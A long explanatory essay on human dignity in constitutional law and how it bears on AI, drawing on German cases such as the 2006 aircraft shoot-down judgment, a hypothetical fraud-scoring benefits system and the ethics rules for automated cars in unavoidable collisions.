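# Human dignity as a legal basis for restricting AI systems

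## Dignity in legal texts and the work it does there

In law, human dignity is the equal worth that a legal system ascribes to every human being, whatever their abilities, conduct or status. The idea is old, but lawyers took it up late. *The Polysemy of the Concept of Human Dignity* (Baudoin, 2024) counts five states with dignity in their constitutions before 1945 and 162 by the 2000s, or 84% of UN members. Judges have since relied on it in cases about abortion, prison conditions and assisted suicide, and legislators now cite it as a ground for regulating artificial intelligence.

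### The founding clauses

The UN General Assembly proclaimed the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* on 10 December 1948. Article 1 begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The Declaration is not a treaty, but it inspired more than seventy of them. Later articles tie dignity to fairly concrete things, such as social security (Article 22) and pay that secures "an existence worthy of human dignity" (Article 23).

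West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, followed on 23 May 1949. Article 1(1) begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" (translation from the legal database Legislationline) and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Under Article 1(3), the basic rights bind parliament, government and courts as directly applicable law, so a judge can enforce them without waiting for a statute. Two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can amend the Basic Law, and often have, but *Inviolable*, a page of the reference site Tatsachen über Deutschland, notes that they cannot amend Article 1.

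The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union dates from 7 December 2000 and became binding in December 2009. Article 1 borrows the German wording: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reprints the official Explanation of the clause on its page *Article 1*. The Explanation describes dignity both as a right in itself and as the "real basis of fundamental rights", and says the authorities must respect it even where they restrict another right. The Explanation is not legally binding, but courts use it to interpret the Charter.

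### After 1945, and what came from Kant

Dignity became more prominent in legal texts after 1945 in response to the atrocities of the preceding years. The preamble to the Universal Declaration refers to "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind", and the members of the Parliamentary Council who drafted Article 1(1) of Germany's Basic Law had the denial of rights under National Socialism in mind, as Bittner notes in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*. Within four years of the war's end, the defeated states of Japan, Italy and West Germany had all written dignity into new constitutions. Some earlier constitutions had also included it. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, lists Mexico in 1917, Weimar Germany and Finland in 1919, Portugal in 1933, Ireland in 1937 and Cuba in 1940 (Baudoin counts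 one fewer), and traces these clauses to a mixture of Enlightenment, republican, socialist and Catholic thought.

Much of the philosophical vocabulary came from Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or others, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but does nothing wrong because the driver took the job for reasons of their own. Someone who forces the driver to drive at gunpoint overrides the driver's own reasons and uses the driver as one might use the bus. Kant based the rule on the claim that rational beings can discover the moral law and govern themselves by it, which makes each of them an end rather than a tool for the ends of others.

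Lawyers kept the prohibition but dropped much of the theory behind it. German courts turned it into the object formula, under which treating a person as a mere object violates dignity. They did not make protection depend on how well someone reasons. A Croatian case shows why that matters. In 2013 a shop alarm went off as a twelve-year-old boy was leaving with his father. A security guard searched the boy in front of a crowd, then went on to check his shoes after the police had found no theft. A local court refused damages because, it said, a child of that age has not yet formed a perception of his own dignity. Croatia's Constitutional Court annulled the decision, citing the national constitution and Article 1 of the EU Charter, as Gabriel Toggenburg recounts in Eurac Research's *The 1st of all EU-r rights*.

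Reading the clauses as Kant in legal form would therefore be a mistake. McCrudden calls what Kant meant by dignity "notoriously contested territory". Catholic and social democratic ideas also shaped the Basic Law. Its drafters debated intensely whether to base Article 1 explicitly on natural law, and settled on wording not tied to any single philosophy. That wording allows a purely Kantian reading but does not require one, so a judge who adopts it is making a choice.

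### Three uses, and one claimant

Lawyers use dignity clauses in at least three ways. They treat dignity as a right on which a person can sue, as a value that guides the reading of other rights, and as a reason for passing legislation.

Suppose a German city buys software that gives every applicant for basic income support a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100, based on addresses, past moves and missed appointments. If the score is above 80, the benefits office withholds payment until an investigator has reviewed the file, which takes about six weeks. One applicant, who has never cheated anyone and has no savings, scores 86 and objects.

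In Germany, a person can sue on the basis of dignity itself, following the Federal Constitutional Court's (Bundesverfassungsgericht) *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*. The case concerned the standard benefit for job-seekers, originally €345 a month for a single adult in western Germany and €207 for a child under 14. The legislature had set the child's rate at a flat 60% of the adult's, and the courts that referred the case doubted that anyone had worked out what children need. The Constitutional Court derived a right to a subsistence minimum from the dignity guarantee in Article 1(1) together with the principle of the social welfare state, and held the rates incompatible with that right. It gave the legislature until the end of the year to recalculate them from "reliable figures and plausible methods of calculation", and allowed people with certain recurring special needs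 to claim directly under the constitution in the meantime.

An applicant left without money for six weeks seems to have a strong claim under that judgment. But the claim hardly depends on the software, since a clerk who stopped the payment on a hunch would leave her just as hungry. If the city kept paying during the investigation, she would have to argue that the scoring itself denies her dignity. She could draw on *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, where Di Carpegna Brivio (2026) argues that an algorithm places a person in a class of statistically similar people, and that the class then defines which opportunities that person gets. A court would be far less certain to find a violation on this ground than on the loss of subsistence.

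The applicant could instead sue on another right, such as equal treatment or data protection, and ask the judge to interpret it in the light of dignity. Neagoe (2025), in *Human Dignity as a Principle of Interpretation of European Union Law*, thinks dignity is most useful to EU judges in this role. The Court of Justice of the EU used dignity this way in a case about what evidence authorities could accept from asylum seekers who feared persecution for being gay. It interpreted the relevant directive to rule out "tests" of homosexuality and films of sexual acts. If the city's rules promised a "fair review" before payment stops, a judge might similarly interpret "fair" to require that a human being hear the applicant's side.

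Alternatively, a legislature may already have banned withholding subsistence based on a score because it considers the practice an affront to dignity. The applicant would then rely on the ban and would not need to prove anything about dignity.

The legal effect of the word "dignity" depends largely on where it appears in a statute. An EU law begins with recitals, numbered statements of reasons that guide interpretation but are not binding. Its articles create duties, rights or prohibitions. In the 2024 directive on the reception of asylum seekers, which the Agency for Fundamental Rights excerpts on the same page, recital 75 states the aim of ensuring "full respect for human dignity". Article 19 obliges member states to provide an adequate standard of living that guarantees subsistence and protects health. An asylum seeker left without food would sue under Article 19, and the recital may help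 the judge decide what counts as adequate. If a law condemned benefit scoring in a recital but had no article against it, our applicant would have no prohibition to enforce.

Legislators sometimes put dignity into an article of a law. Toggenburg gives the example of the EU regulation on clinical trials, which permits a trial only if the dignity of its subjects prevails over all other interests. This binds everyone who runs a trial, but it leaves judges the difficult task of deciding what dignity requires.

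### Weighing dignity, or refusing to

If the applicant finds a right to rely on, the city will reply that it is protecting public money. Most rights can be limited for good enough reasons, and Article 29 of the Universal Declaration accepts limits for the sake of other people's rights and the general welfare. European courts usually test such limits for proportionality, which means that a measure may restrict a right if it is suitable, necessary and not excessive for a legitimate aim. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim. The score is suitable if people above 80 cheat more often than people below. Withholding payment is necessary if checks after payment would catch fewer cheats. Even then, six weeks without income may be too much to ask for what the city saves. The answers depend on evidence, and a city with a very accurate system might win.

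When the protection of dignity is absolute, no competing interest can justify an infringement. A finding that the city has violated dignity therefore ends the case, however accurate its software is. The dispute is then about whether there was a violation at all.

Dignity does not have this status everywhere. France's constitution does not expressly mention human dignity. The Constitutional Council derived the principle in 1994 from the preamble to the 1946 constitution, and Baudoin reports that in the same decision it held that dignity must be reconciled with other principles, including individual freedom. Even in Germany, where the Bundesverfassungsgericht described respect for each person's dignity as having "an absolute effect", the state must honour the subsistence guarantee, but the legislature has latitude to decide what form it takes, including the amount paid.

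### Horák's three variables

The Czech constitutional lawyer Filip Horák has made the most systematic attempt to sort out these uses. His *Human Dignity in Legal Argumentation* (2022) examines how dignity functions as an argument in court, rather than what it means. He grades each function as weak, medium or strong on three variables: how much content dignity can have, how much force it has against competing rights and values, and how directly a court can apply it. He finds three legitimate functions.

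| Function | Width of content | Argumentative force | Applicability in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative individual right | Weak: honour and reputation only | Weak: other rights can outweigh it | Strong: a person can sue on it |
| Objective value | Medium: a selected set of rights | Medium: only other values can outweigh it | Medium: through the selected rights |
| Source of human rights | Strong: any right whatever | Strong: nothing can outweigh it | Weak: a background for interpretation |

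The grid shows a trade-off: dignity can be broad and supreme as long as courts never decide a case on it alone, or courts can decide cases on it as long as it stays narrow and can be weighed against other considerations. Horák illustrates the narrow kind with a 2005 Czech judgment in which a critic's freedom of speech outweighed a pop singer's right to her good name. On this view, our applicant may complain that the score labels her a probable cheat, and the court will weigh that complaint like any other.

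Horák's functions do not exactly match the three uses above. The right to sue corresponds to his relative individual right, while guidance in interpreting other rights covers both the objective value and the source of rights. Dignity as a reason for legislation falls outside his scheme because he is concerned with arguments before courts. His variables still apply to it. A legislature may give dignity whatever content it likes, and a court applies the resulting article with whatever force the article has. This is probably why this use is the easiest of the three for a software company to accept.

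Horák argues that problems arise when courts combine the strong features of several functions of dignity. He derives eleven such hybrids. The most powerful are broad, absolute and directly applicable, and they work like axioms. Once a court accepts that dignity is at stake, the other side has no argument left. His chief example is the German judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft. The losing side's best response is to claim dignity too, which leaves the court comparing two claims of equal weight. In 2016 the Czech Constitutional Court had to decide whether to open communist-era files containing sensitive personal data. It found dignity both in the privacy of the people the regime had persecuted and in their relatives' wish to know what had happened to them. The relatives won by eight votes to seven. The city in our example could similarly invoke the dignity of honest claimants who depend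 on a fund that fraud drains.

Horák accepts that German judges must treat dignity as absolute, since the Basic Law calls it "inviolable". He advises them to give it one narrow meaning and keep to it. This is a sensible remedy for unpredictability, but it has a bigger drawback than he acknowledges. He argues that dignity as a right need only cover reputation because other rights already protect the rest, yet the Basic Law has no separate article on subsistence. If the judges had confined dignity to reputation in 2010, they would have needed another legal basis for the right to a minimum income, and it is not obvious what they could have used.

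The applicant's prospects depend on which of these functions her court gives dignity, and she may not learn that until judgment. The city's lawyers have to advise before the software runs, and the company that sells it has to decide what to build even earlier. Can any of them use human dignity to tell in advance which deployments of AI are unlawful?

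## The rule against treating a person as a mere object

German lawyers have spent about seventy years trying to turn dignity into a test that someone could apply in advance. The result is the object formula, which forbids treating a person as a mere object. Judges seldom decide a case on it, but in 2006 they used it to strike down a law that allowed the air force to shoot at hijacked airliners.

### Dürig's wording and the 1970 correction

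The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig set out to derive a working system of basic rights from Article 1(1) in *Der Grundrechtssatz von der Menschenwürde* (1956). In his classic wording of the formula, a violation occurs when someone degrades the concrete human being "to an object, to a mere means, to a replaceable quantity". The German for "replaceable", *vertretbar*, is the civil code's word for fungible goods such as grain, where any sack can replace another.

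Dürig defined what violates dignity but not dignity itself. The legal philosopher Horst Dreier, writing in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2001), sees two advantages in this approach. People who disagree about what dignity is can agree that torture violates it, and judges can treat the protection as absolute without much difficulty as long as they keep to such clear cases. The approach is harder to apply to milder cases. Bratiloveanu (2014), in *Objektformel*, reports that Dürig's own examples of treating a person as a thing included registering them, which tax offices do routinely.

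The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in its judgment of 15 December 1970. Parliament had amended the Basic Law to let the authorities open letters and tap telephones without telling the person afterwards, under the supervision of a body other than a court. The state of Hesse argued that this violated dignity. Dürig supplied one of the expert opinions listed in the judgment.

The majority rejected Hesse's argument and made the formula harder to satisfy. It held that such general formulas can only indicate the direction in which judges may find violations. It reasoned that people are often mere objects of circumstances, of social development and even of the law, since they must obey it whatever their interests. For a violation, the treatment therefore had to call the person's quality as a subject into question in principle, or show arbitrary disregard for their dignity in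 the particular case. As Bratiloveanu recounts, the treatment also had to express contempt for the value that people have as persons. In the majority's view, tapping telephones to protect the democratic order did not express contempt, and the substitute for judicial review was adequate. According to the European Court of Human Rights' later summary in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the Court struck down the law only insofar as it let officials keep the surveillance secret from the person once disclosure would no longer endanger its purpose.

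Three judges dissented because they thought the state may not treat a person impersonally, like a thing, even with good intentions. Their view has since gained ground. When the Federal Constitutional Court (2004) ruled on bugging private homes, it cited both the majority's passage and the dissent. It no longer mentioned contempt and asked instead whether the authorities fail to respect the value that every human being has. This change matters for software because a city that uses it to score people for fraud risk usually does not act out of contempt for them.

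The current test is roughly that the state violates dignity when it treats someone in a way that denies, in principle, their standing as a conscious subject or holder of rights, and so withholds the respect it owes every human being. Judges apply the test case by case, and a good purpose does not excuse a violation.

### The Aviation Security Act

In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed without harming anyone. The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, and the act took effect in January 2005.

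Section 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated a plan to use it to kill people and shooting was the only way to avert the danger. Air force pilots first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. They could then force it off course, force it to land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. The defence minister could order an attack only if these steps failed. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, all of whom flew often, challenged the section, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

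The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) starts from the right to life. Parliament can limit that right by statute, as it does when it lets police shoot an attacker, but the statute must respect dignity. The Court then considered the passengers' position when the order to shoot down the plane is given. They are trapped, they did nothing to cause the danger, and they cannot protect themselves from what the state is about to do. The hijackers already treat them as objects. By shooting, the state does the same, because it kills them "as a means to save others" and decides on its own whether they live. In the Court's view, this denies them the value that every human being has.

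The judges also doubted that the minister would know enough to give the order. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that even in ideal weather an interceptor's crew can learn little about events on board, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. A cabin crew union pointed out that messages have to pass from cabin to cockpit to ground while the situation changes within seconds. Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, adds that raising the alarm takes about fifteen minutes and reaching the aircraft another fifteen, in a country that an airliner can cross in an hour.

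The wording of the judgment suggests that these facts were a secondary reason for the decision, though Lepsius thinks they did a good deal to persuade the Court. The Court held it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" implies that the answer would be the same even if perfect sensors removed the uncertainties.

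### Five defences

Supporters of the law gave several arguments that shooting down the aircraft might be compatible with the passengers' dignity. One was that anyone who boards an aircraft presumably consents to the air force shooting it down in such an emergency. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". It did not consider what would follow if a passenger had actually agreed.

The Court held that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It therefore rejected a more serious argument, that shooting down the aircraft would take very little from the passengers because they would die within minutes anyway. It added that officials could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed. On 11 September 2001, passengers may have forced one of the four hijacked aircraft off its course.

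Others had suggested that people inside an aircraft that has become a weapon are part of the weapon and must put up with the consequences. The Court found this argument the most offensive of the five, because its explicit premise is that human beings are parts of a thing. Accepting it would mean justifying the treatment of people as objects by calling them objects.

The judges did not decide whether the Basic Law contains a duty to sacrifice one's life for the community. The argument for such a duty concerned attacks that aim to destroy the state and its legal order, whereas the Act dealt with grave accidents, including those caused by ordinary criminals or mentally unstable people.

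The remaining argument was that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground from unlawful attack. Otto Schily, then interior minister, had relied on this duty. The Court accepted it and acknowledged that the authorities usually have wide discretion in how they fulfil it. But the Court held that they may use only constitutional means and that the passengers have a claim to protection too. Lepsius was struck by how briefly the Court dealt with this point and predicted the end of duties to protect in German law, but the Court invoked such a duty again in its 2021 climate ruling.

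### What the judgment allowed and left open

The Court had no objection on dignity grounds to shooting at an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only attackers. An unmanned aircraft has nobody aboard whom the state could treat as an object. Attackers have the same dignity as anyone else, but the Court held that the state treats them as responsible subjects when it makes them bear the consequences of their own plan. They can avert the shot at any time by abandoning it. The Court also assigned them the risk of a misunderstanding, since a pilot who means no harm can respond to a warning shot by turning away or landing.

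The Court tested for proportionality only at this stage, which it never reached in the passengers' case. It found that saving lives is a weighty enough aim to justify killing the attackers, and that shooting down the plane could be suitable and necessary in at least some cases. It warned against doing so where falling debris would certainly harm people in a densely populated area.

The Court did not say whether a minister who gave the order anyway, or a pilot who carried it out, would be guilty of a crime. German criminal law distinguishes lawful acts from those that are wrong but excusable, and the judgment does not rule out an excuse. The Court also limited its reasoning to deployments outside a state of war.

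### The competence ground and the drone law of 2026

The Court also struck down section 14(3) for a reason unrelated to dignity. Under the Basic Law, policing is mainly the states' task, and the federal armed forces may help them only in narrow circumstances, such as natural disasters and especially grave accidents. In 2006 the First Senate, one of the Court's two chambers, held that this help could not include the use of military weapons. It therefore declared all of section 14(3) void, even as applied to unmanned aircraft.

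Lepsius notes that the judges could have stopped there. Instead they went on to decide the dignity question, which limited what parliament could do next, because parliament can amend the rules on the armed forces but not the guarantee of dignity.

The court later revised the competence ground but left its holding on dignity unchanged. In July 2012 both Senates, sitting as the plenum, held that the armed forces may use military weapons in such emergencies, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. They also held that in a disaster affecting more than one state, the federal cabinet as a whole must decide on the deployment, even in urgent cases. In March 2013 the Second Senate accordingly struck down the rule that had let the defence minister decide alone when time was short.

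Parliament has since used some of this latitude. A government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), responded to a rise in drone sightings over critical infrastructure since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its new section 15a allows the armed forces to use weapons against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The bill passed unchanged on 26 February 2026 as the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that the governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD. junge Welt's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* reports that the Bundesrat also approved it.

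The new power does not extend to aircraft that carry only attackers, although the 2006 judgment found no dignity objection to shooting at them. The legal argument since then has been about which authority may act. *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026), a post on Verfassungsblog, proposes that the armed forces deal with reconnaissance drones over military sites and the state police with those over civilian ones. The object formula plays no part in that argument because drones carry no people.

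### Is the formula circular?

Dreier objects that the formula is a tautology, since it amounts to saying that someone violates human dignity by degrading a human being. The circularity is clearer in German, where *herabgewürdigt* (degraded) contains *Würde* (dignity). Judges can find a violation by describing the person as an object, or reject one by replying that everyone has to put up with something. Dreier's example is a Frankfurt court that found a violation where the authorities had given a drug dealer an emetic to recover swallowed drugs. The court got from Kant to that result in only two or three sentences. Litigants have made the same argument over far smaller matters. One person took a complaint through three courts because an official computer system printed the "ö" in their name as "oe".

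The 2006 judgment is less vulnerable to this objection because it rests on facts that an outsider can check. The passengers had not caused the danger, could not avoid the shot and would almost certainly die. If the aircraft carries only attackers, the result is the opposite, whereas the result of a circular test would not depend on the facts in this way.

The weakest step in the judgment is the claim that the state uses the passengers as a means. The air force does not need the passengers for anything and would shoot down the plane just as readily without them aboard. By contrast, a surgeon who kills one patient to transplant the organs into five others needs the victim's body. Many philosophers see a moral difference between killing someone as a means and killing them as a foreseen side effect. If the object formula covered only people whom the state uses as tools, the passengers' claim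 would be doubtful.

The judgment is easier to defend on the ground that the state claims a general power to dispose of innocent people who have no say and cannot escape. On this reading, a person can be treated as an object without being useful to anyone. This matters for AI because the people a system harms are often incidental to its purpose.

### The people on the ground

Suppose an airliner with 150 people aboard is heading for a stadium with 40,000 spectators. Under the Court's reasoning, those numbers make no difference. Lepsius writes that the Court denied parliament "the right to make tragic choices". The spectators are also innocent, and the Court observed that people in the target area typically cannot get out of the way.

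Defenders of the judgment reply that killing is different from failing to save, because the state would itself kill the passengers, whereas the hijackers would kill the spectators. Critics think a government that has a missile ready and decides not to fire has also chosen who will die. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about this, and the court did not resolve the question, although it clearly took the defenders' side.

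The judgment is narrower than its critics sometimes assume. The state can still secure cockpit doors, evacuate the stadium and try to force the aircraft off course. The Court ruled on a statute that made the killing lawful in advance, and it left a criminal court free to excuse a minister who broke the law in a real emergency. That excuse is harder to apply to automation, because engineers who program a machine to fire under stated conditions decide beforehand for every case, as a legislature does, while a minister can break a rule and answer for it afterwards.

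### Absolute protection and hidden weighing

If a finding of violation ends the case, judges have a reason to define violations narrowly. In 1970 the majority did so by requiring contempt. In 2004 the Court did so less obviously, in a case about a constitutional amendment that allowed the police to bug private homes. It held that a core of private life has absolute protection, which the state may not weigh against the needs of law enforcement even for the most serious crimes. Whether a matter belongs to the core depends partly on how far it affects other people or the common good, and conversations about specific crimes fall outside. If a suspect tells a spouse about feelings of despair and then says where the stolen money is, only the first part of the conversation is inside the core. The interest in solving crimes therefore helps determine what dignity protects, even though it was not supposed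 to count against dignity.

Dreier anticipated this three years earlier, arguing that once judges combine dignity with other rights, they no longer treat it as absolute and weigh it against other interests as usual. The extreme example is the "Erlangen baby" case, in which doctors maintained the bodily functions of a brain-dead pregnant woman. Some people accepted that this violated her dignity but justified it by the child's interest in living.

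Several scholars have concluded that judges should openly weigh competing considerations. In 2003, Matthias Herdegen's commentary on Article 1 replaced Dürig's in a leading handbook on the Basic Law. Herdegen kept an absolute core but argued that, outside it, judges must consider the purpose and circumstances of a treatment before deciding whether it violates dignity. He also argued that the strength of the protection could vary, for example with the development of an embryo. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, objected in a newspaper article titled "Human Dignity Was Inviolable", which put the first sentence of the Basic Law into the past tense.

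According to Lepsius, scholars turned to graded dignity to escape the all-or-nothing results that followed when the Court tied dignity to life in its 1975 abortion decision. He thinks the Court quietly retreated from that link in 2006, when it held the statute unconstitutional because of how the passengers were treated rather than because they would die. If he is right, graded dignity is less necessary. His reading is generous, however, because the Court cited the right to life and dignity together throughout the 2006 judgment.

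Robert Alexy, the best-known German theorist of proportionality, offers a different account in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*. For Alexy, Article 1(1) contains both a rule and a principle. The rule is absolute, so no violation of dignity is ever lawful. But judges find out what violates the rule by weighing the principle of dignity against competing principles. Alexy's later work expresses this weighing as a formula:

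W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

In the formula, I is the seriousness of the harm to each side, scored 1, 2 or 4. A is the abstract weight of each principle, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, scored 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the other prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the legislature may choose.

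In the aircraft case, if the number of people on each side is ignored, the harm is 4 for the passengers and 4 for the people on the ground. The abstract weights cancel out because both sides claim the same rights. The passengers' deaths are certain (R₁ = 1), but it is only plausible that shooting will save anyone (R₂ = ½). W is then 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the passengers' rights prevail. If the minister has fully reliable information, R₂ rises to 1, W falls to 1, and parliament may authorise shooting the aircraft down. Better surveillance technology could therefore make the killing lawful on this approach, but not under the Court's.

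In *Human Dignity* (2015), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, treats the question as one of constitutional design. He distinguishes dignity as a value, which underlies the whole constitution, from dignity as an individual right. The right can be broad if the state may limit it proportionately, as in Israel, but has to be narrow if it is absolute, as in Germany. Horák's grid contains the same trade-off.

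German judges sometimes weigh interests when they decide what counts as a violation, as the advocates of balancing say, but this does not make absolute protection meaningless. In 2006 the Court never asked how many lives on the ground would justify the loss of those on board, which a proportionality test would almost certainly have required. The bugging case gives weaker support for absolute protection. A lawyer who advises on a new technology can be confident that no public interest will excuse a clear violation, but public interests may still affect whether a court finds one.

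### Putting the test to an AI system

The cases yield questions a lawyer can ask about any system a public authority uses. The table applies these questions to the people in the aircraft and to the benefits applicant whose payments the city stopped because of her fraud score.

| Question | Passengers | Attackers | Benefits applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person avert the treatment? | No | Yes, by turning away or landing | Hardly, since past moves and addresses are fixed |
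| Does it respond to the person's own conduct? | No | Yes | Partly: missed appointments count, but so do addresses |
| Does the person have a say, or access to review? | No | They can respond to warnings | An investigator reviews the file, and she can go to court |
| Who benefits? | People on the ground | People on the ground | The public purse |
| What does the person lose? | Life | Life | Six weeks' income |

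No single factor decides whether a person has been treated as a mere object. When the state shoots down a hijacked plane, the attackers lose as much as the passengers do, but the state does not violate the attackers' dignity. An authority also may not excuse treating a person as a mere object by citing a good purpose, accurate software, the number of people who gain, or consent that it has merely presumed.

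The answers are mixed in the applicant's case. Her score depends largely on things she cannot change, and the scoring treats her as a member of a class. But a person will review her file, and she can challenge the decision. Under the 1970 judgment, she cannot win merely by showing that the city subjected her to a procedure without regard to her interests. A German court would probably find that the scoring alone does not violate the object formula. Her case would be stronger if the city abolished the review and told her that nobody could explain or reverse the result. She would then have no say in a decision about her own livelihood, which is much closer to the passengers' situation.

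In the 2004 judgment, the Court also held that dignity may require the police not to rely on automatic recording alone when they bug a home, because they must be able to stop at any time if the conversation enters the core of private life. Recorders in 2004 could not distinguish intimate conversation from the planning of a crime, so an officer had to listen. A language model can make that distinction and could switch the microphone off itself, perhaps faster than an officer would. But it has to process the intimate words to recognise them, and the Court also held that the police may not intrude on the core to find out whether they have reached it. The judges did not have to decide whether software intrudes when no human hears the conversation.

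## Machines and decisions about who dies

Germany has written rules for cars whose software may have to choose whom to hit, but governments are still arguing about whether to write any for weapons that select people as targets.

### The 2017 rules and section 1e

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a fourteen-member ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules, mostly about ordinary safety. Rule 2, for instance, allows the licensing of automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Rule 7 requires the software to allow damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.

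Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, in which a car can spare one person only by hitting another. The commission thought nobody could program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question. A German court may excuse a driver who unlawfully swerves into one pedestrian to save three, as it might excuse the minister in the aircraft case. The same excuse may not cover an engineer who programs the car to swerve, because the engineer has months to think about the decision.

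Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who have no part in them. But under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

A car probably cannot reduce the number of people it injures without at some point counting three people as more than one. The commission was aware of this problem. It first held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save others, then allowed that the answer might differ if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. The members acknowledged that they had not fully agreed on this and recommended further study.

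Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added by an act of July 2021, applies to vehicles that drive themselves in approved operating areas, with a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate them remotely. Their accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not give either life more weight because of personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 regulation on the type approval of fully automated vehicles contains almost the same ban.

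Parliament enacted the commission's ban on using personal features but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another. The number of people in the road is not a personal feature of any of them, so Section 1e does not forbid a car to take that number into account. It does not clearly require this either, unless a court interprets the duty to reduce harm that way.

The ban that parliament did enact is fairly easy to apply. Suppose a car's cameras classify pedestrians as adults or children. The software may use that label to slow down near a school, because children run into the road without looking, but not to steer towards an adult rather than a child when the car must hit one of them. To test compliance, an auditor could check whether the label feeds into the formula that ranks the car's possible manoeuvres once a collision is unavoidable.

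An 80-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to die from an impact at 30 km/h, so software that minimises expected deaths would steer towards the younger person. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour this, but the ban on weighting seems to forbid it. The ban should prevail, since it deals specifically with danger to life. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives a harder example, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably save a life, but it would also penalise that rider for being careful. It is unclear whether wearing a helmet counts as a "personal characteristic".

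The German rule departs from public opinion. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about forty million decisions from an online game in which players chose whom a driverless car should kill. Their preference for sparing the young was among the strongest. If dignity is the same at every age, a legislature cannot write that preference into law, however many people share it.

### Four people and four places

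Suppose the brakes of an automated car fail on a street with four people, three in the car's path and one beside it. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, and the engineers have to choose a rule before anyone knows who is where. If the car keeps its course, it hits three people, so each person's risk is 3 in 4. If it swerves, it hits one, so each person's risk is 1 in 4. All four would choose swerving in advance out of self-interest alone.

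Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) build on this kind of reasoning in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*. They argue that a policy of minimising casualties does not treat anyone merely as a means to the safety of others, because it lowers everyone's risk beforehand. The ethics commission similarly compared such programming to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The commission thought the programming could be compatible with dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

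The argument from advance benefit is better than the argument from presumed consent, which the Constitutional Court rejected in 2006, because it requires only that the rule be in each person's interest, as it is in the example. Presumed consent requires passengers to have agreed to something they never considered.

But the same argument would have saved the Aviation Security Act from being struck down. Imagine that the airliner has 150 people aboard, the stadium has 40,000 spectators, and each person was equally likely to be in any of those 40,150 seats. If the air force doesn't shoot, they all die. If it does, 150 die, and each person's risk of death falls from certainty to about 0.4%. This is a far better trade-off than in the car example, and even the passengers lose only a few minutes of life.

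The Federal Constitutional Court still struck down the Act. The complainants could have reasoned about the law in advance, since the court admitted their complaint because they flew often and should not have to wait until they became victims. But the court judged the law from the position of those on board when the minister gives the order. From that position, the person standing beside the car's path also has a complaint, because they were safe until the car swerved.

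Anyone defending the swerve must therefore find a difference between the car and the aircraft. One possible difference is that the car is the source of the danger whichever way it goes, so a manufacturer whose car drives into three people cannot attribute their deaths to someone else, such as a hijacker. Philippa Foot drew this distinction in 1967 using the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer only towards five people or one and kills someone either way. If killing is unavoidable, the objection to killing one person to save others is much weaker.

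This difference probably matters most, but it does not fit the commission's wording well. The commission was prepared to consider numbers where everyone concerned is already in imminent danger. That covers a car that can only go left into one cyclist or right into three, but less clearly covers someone on the pavement whom the car would otherwise have missed.

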